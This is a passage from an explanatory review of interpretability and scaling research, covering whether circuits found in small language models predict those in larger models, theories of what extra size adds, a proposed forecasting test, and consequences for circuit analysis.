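Shao and colleagues report higher recovery in the harder cases, such as 50% for Llama-3 from 1B to 8B, because they divide the predicted score by the direct one without first subtracting the random score. The success in the first row is also partly due to a weak comparison. The predicted circuits for the 3B and 8B models had similar scores, but the circuit found directly in the 3B model scored less than half as high as the one found directly in the 8B model.

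The small model's scores contained useful information, because the predictions got worse when the researchers shuffled them. Matching components by their relative depth alone did no better than chance. However, the researchers trained the conversion table by intervening on the larger model, so the method could not predict the circuit of a model that does not exist yet.

### Networks of different widths

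The modular-addition experiments compared networks of different widths without adjusting the learning rate. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by using μP, a method that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the width so that internal features change by a similar amount during training at any width.

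With these settings, sufficiently wide networks learned in nearly the same way. They had the same loss throughout training, gave similar scores to individual test examples, and had similar internal features and attention patterns. On a simple image task, a width of about 128 was enough for this through a full pass over five million images. ImageNet, a harder image task, needed about 512, and a language model trained on Wikipedia text needed about 4,000. On the harder tasks, narrower networks matched the wide ones early in training and then fell behind.

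Vyas and colleagues distinguished two reasons for this gap. Narrow networks vary more with their random starting weights, and averaging many of them removes that variation. But on the harder tasks, even a large ensemble of narrow networks did worse than a single wide one, so the narrow networks also shared errors that averaging could not remove. These shared errors correspond to the first term in the earlier formula for averages.

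In contrast, Chirkova and colleagues found that sixteen thin networks beat one wide network with the same total number of weights. Vyas and colleagues, however, did not hold that total fixed, and they mostly used each training example only once. Training repeatedly on the same examples, as is usual for the kind of task Chirkova and colleagues used, may leave more random variation for an ensemble to average out.

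### What a larger model adds

A larger model may contain more copies of the parts a smaller one already has. It would then make the same kinds of mistake but less often, because the copies' errors would partly cancel. The shared errors that Vyas and colleagues found show that this cannot be the whole explanation, at least for width.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that larger models have skills that smaller ones lack. They assume that a model either has or lacks each skill, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the total frequency of all skills after the first n is roughly proportional to n^−α. Suppose that every missing skill adds the same loss whenever it is needed, and that each skill takes up C weights. A model with N weights then has room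 for about N/C skills, and the part of its loss due to missing skills is proportional to N^−α.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask appeared about 25 times as often as the tenth most common. Networks learned each subtask abruptly once they were large enough, but the average loss fell smoothly as network size increased because the subtasks required different sizes.

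Language models fit this picture less well. The average loss of the first six Pythia models fell by about 6% with each doubling of size, in proportion to N^−0.083. The loss on some words dropped suddenly at one size, but on most words it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these words takes several skills. Adding copies could also produce gradual improvement, so these curves do not distinguish the two explanations. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of the number of weights well, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

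In *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, Gokhale (2023) proposes that a network moves from one "heuristic model" to another during training, and that a larger network has more of them available. A heuristic model is a method that gives a prediction for every input, so the term covers everything a network does rather than one of its rules of thumb. In this account, an ability appears suddenly when a newly available heuristic model completes a path from a poor method to a good one.

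Gokhale's theory is harder to test because nobody can list the available heuristic models or measure the paths between them. It also overlaps with the theory of skills, since a better heuristic model contains more skills. The main difference is that in Gokhale's theory, a larger network could replace a smaller one's method instead of adding to it.

A researcher could distinguish between the three possibilities by comparing a small model with a large one. They would match each part of the small model's circuit with one part of the large model's circuit that has the same effect on the answers, then remove all the unmatched parts of the large model's circuit at once.

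| What size added | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Copies of existing parts | Margins shrink on all kinds of question, with scattered new errors |
| New skills | Only the kinds of question that the small model cannot answer fail |
| A different method | Questions that the small model answers correctly fail too |

For addition, if the large model had extra copies of the rough sum and the last-digit rule, the removal would make it less reliable on every sum. If it had added a rule for three-digit numbers, it would fail only on those. If it had switched to adding column by column, it would fail on two-digit sums too, and the researcher might find few matching parts. A real model could do all three on different tasks. The result would also be hard to interpret if the remaining parts compensated for the removal.

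### A forecasting test

Researchers usually compare circuits after analysing both models, when it is easy to find similarities. A forecast made before anyone opens the larger model is a stricter test. It could work as follows:

1. Train models of at least four or five sizes on the same text in the same order, with several random starts for each size. Adjust the learning rate to the size, and choose a task that even the smallest model does well.
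2. In each model, find the smallest set of components whose joint removal breaks the task, for example by reducing the average margin by 80%. Joint removal matters because single removals miss components that can replace one another.
3. Measure how strongly the errors of these components correlate, using only inputs on which all of them are active.
4. Fit the trends in the number of components and in the correlation. Publish a prediction for a larger model, with a range of uncertainty.
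5. Analyse the larger model and compare the result with the prediction. Also compare it with two simple guesses: that the number stays the same, and that it grows in proportion to the number of components in the model.

Suppose the number of components rises from 6 to 15 as the model grows from 100 million to 800 million weights, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The number has grown by a factor of about 1.36 with each doubling in model size, so if that rate continues, a model with 3.2 billion weights would have about 28 components. By the earlier formula, M/(1 + (M − 1)r), 15 components are equivalent to 3.9 independent ones and 28 are equivalent to 4.4, so the larger model would gain little more from averaging despite having nearly twice as many components. If the correlation in the larger model were 0.05 instead, its 28 components would be equivalent to about 12 independent ones.

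Venkatesh's figures for Pythia allow a rough test of the method, although they do not include correlations. Extending the trend from the two smaller models predicts that removing about 24 heads will break factual recall in Pythia-6.9B, but it actually took 93. For the sentences about names, the trend predicts one head, and it took three. Two models are too few for a reliable trend, and Pythia-160M was an odd starting point for facts because breaking the task meant removing 135 of its 144 heads. For induction, the same method predicts about 30 removals for Pythia-12B, the largest model in the family.

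The test should also record the smallest set of components that can do the task alone. Schiffman kept training two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 long after they had learned it. The number of directions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but the number he had to remove to reduce the networks to chance accuracy grew considerably. The networks had accumulated redundant frequencies until they used nearly all 26 possible ones. A growing gap between the two numbers is therefore a sign of redundancy.

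The extra frequencies appeared only when weight decay continued. This conflicts with the earlier weight calculation, which suggested that weight decay should favour few frequencies in networks with three or more layers of weights. Schiffman's explanation may not apply either, because it assumes that a frequency's strength is proportional to the size of its weights. That would be true with one layer, but in deeper networks the strength grows faster. A forecast should therefore use comparable weight decay and training time across sizes, since both can change redundancy even at a fixed size.

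### Consequences for interpretability

Removing one circuit can understate its role, as it did with GPT-2's name movers. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, although Lieberum and colleagues could not establish why. To learn what a circuit normally contributes, a researcher should measure its direct effect as well as the damage from removing it. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour also has to find the backups, and may have to repeat the search after further training. In Schiffman's networks, removing enough directions to stop a newly trained network from adding would not have stopped it after further training.

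An accurate explanation of one circuit may cover only part of a behaviour. A circuit that keeps 80% of a model's performance could preserve 80% of it on every example, or all of it on four examples out of five and none on the fifth, where the model uses something else. The average is the same either way, so researchers have to check individual examples or groups of similar ones.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping examples by the components they depend on before looking for circuits, because pooling them can make several mechanisms look like one circuit. For example, earlier work had identified a single circuit for tracking which facts belong to which person or object, but later work cited in the paper found three interacting mechanisms. The paper's method sometimes found circuits that differed in scope. In one case, a circuit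 for problems with three numbers also worked for problems with two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three.

An explanation that matches a model's behavior on ordinary inputs may still fail on unusual ones. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions were enough to describe how Chinchilla's correct letter heads choose between A, B, C and D. They thought these dimensions might represent an item's position in a list, so they replaced the labels with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P. The heads simplified to three dimensions then recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the loss, so part of what looked like a general rule about position was specific to the usual letters.

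A small model can predict a larger one's mechanism well on easy questions but poorly on hard ones. Vyas and colleagues showed that wide networks agree on test examples similar to their training data, which leaves open whether they would agree on very different examples. Venkatesh found that the most important heads in the two larger Pythia models changed between easier and harder facts. A forecast should therefore include unusual inputs, chosen before the researchers examine the larger model.
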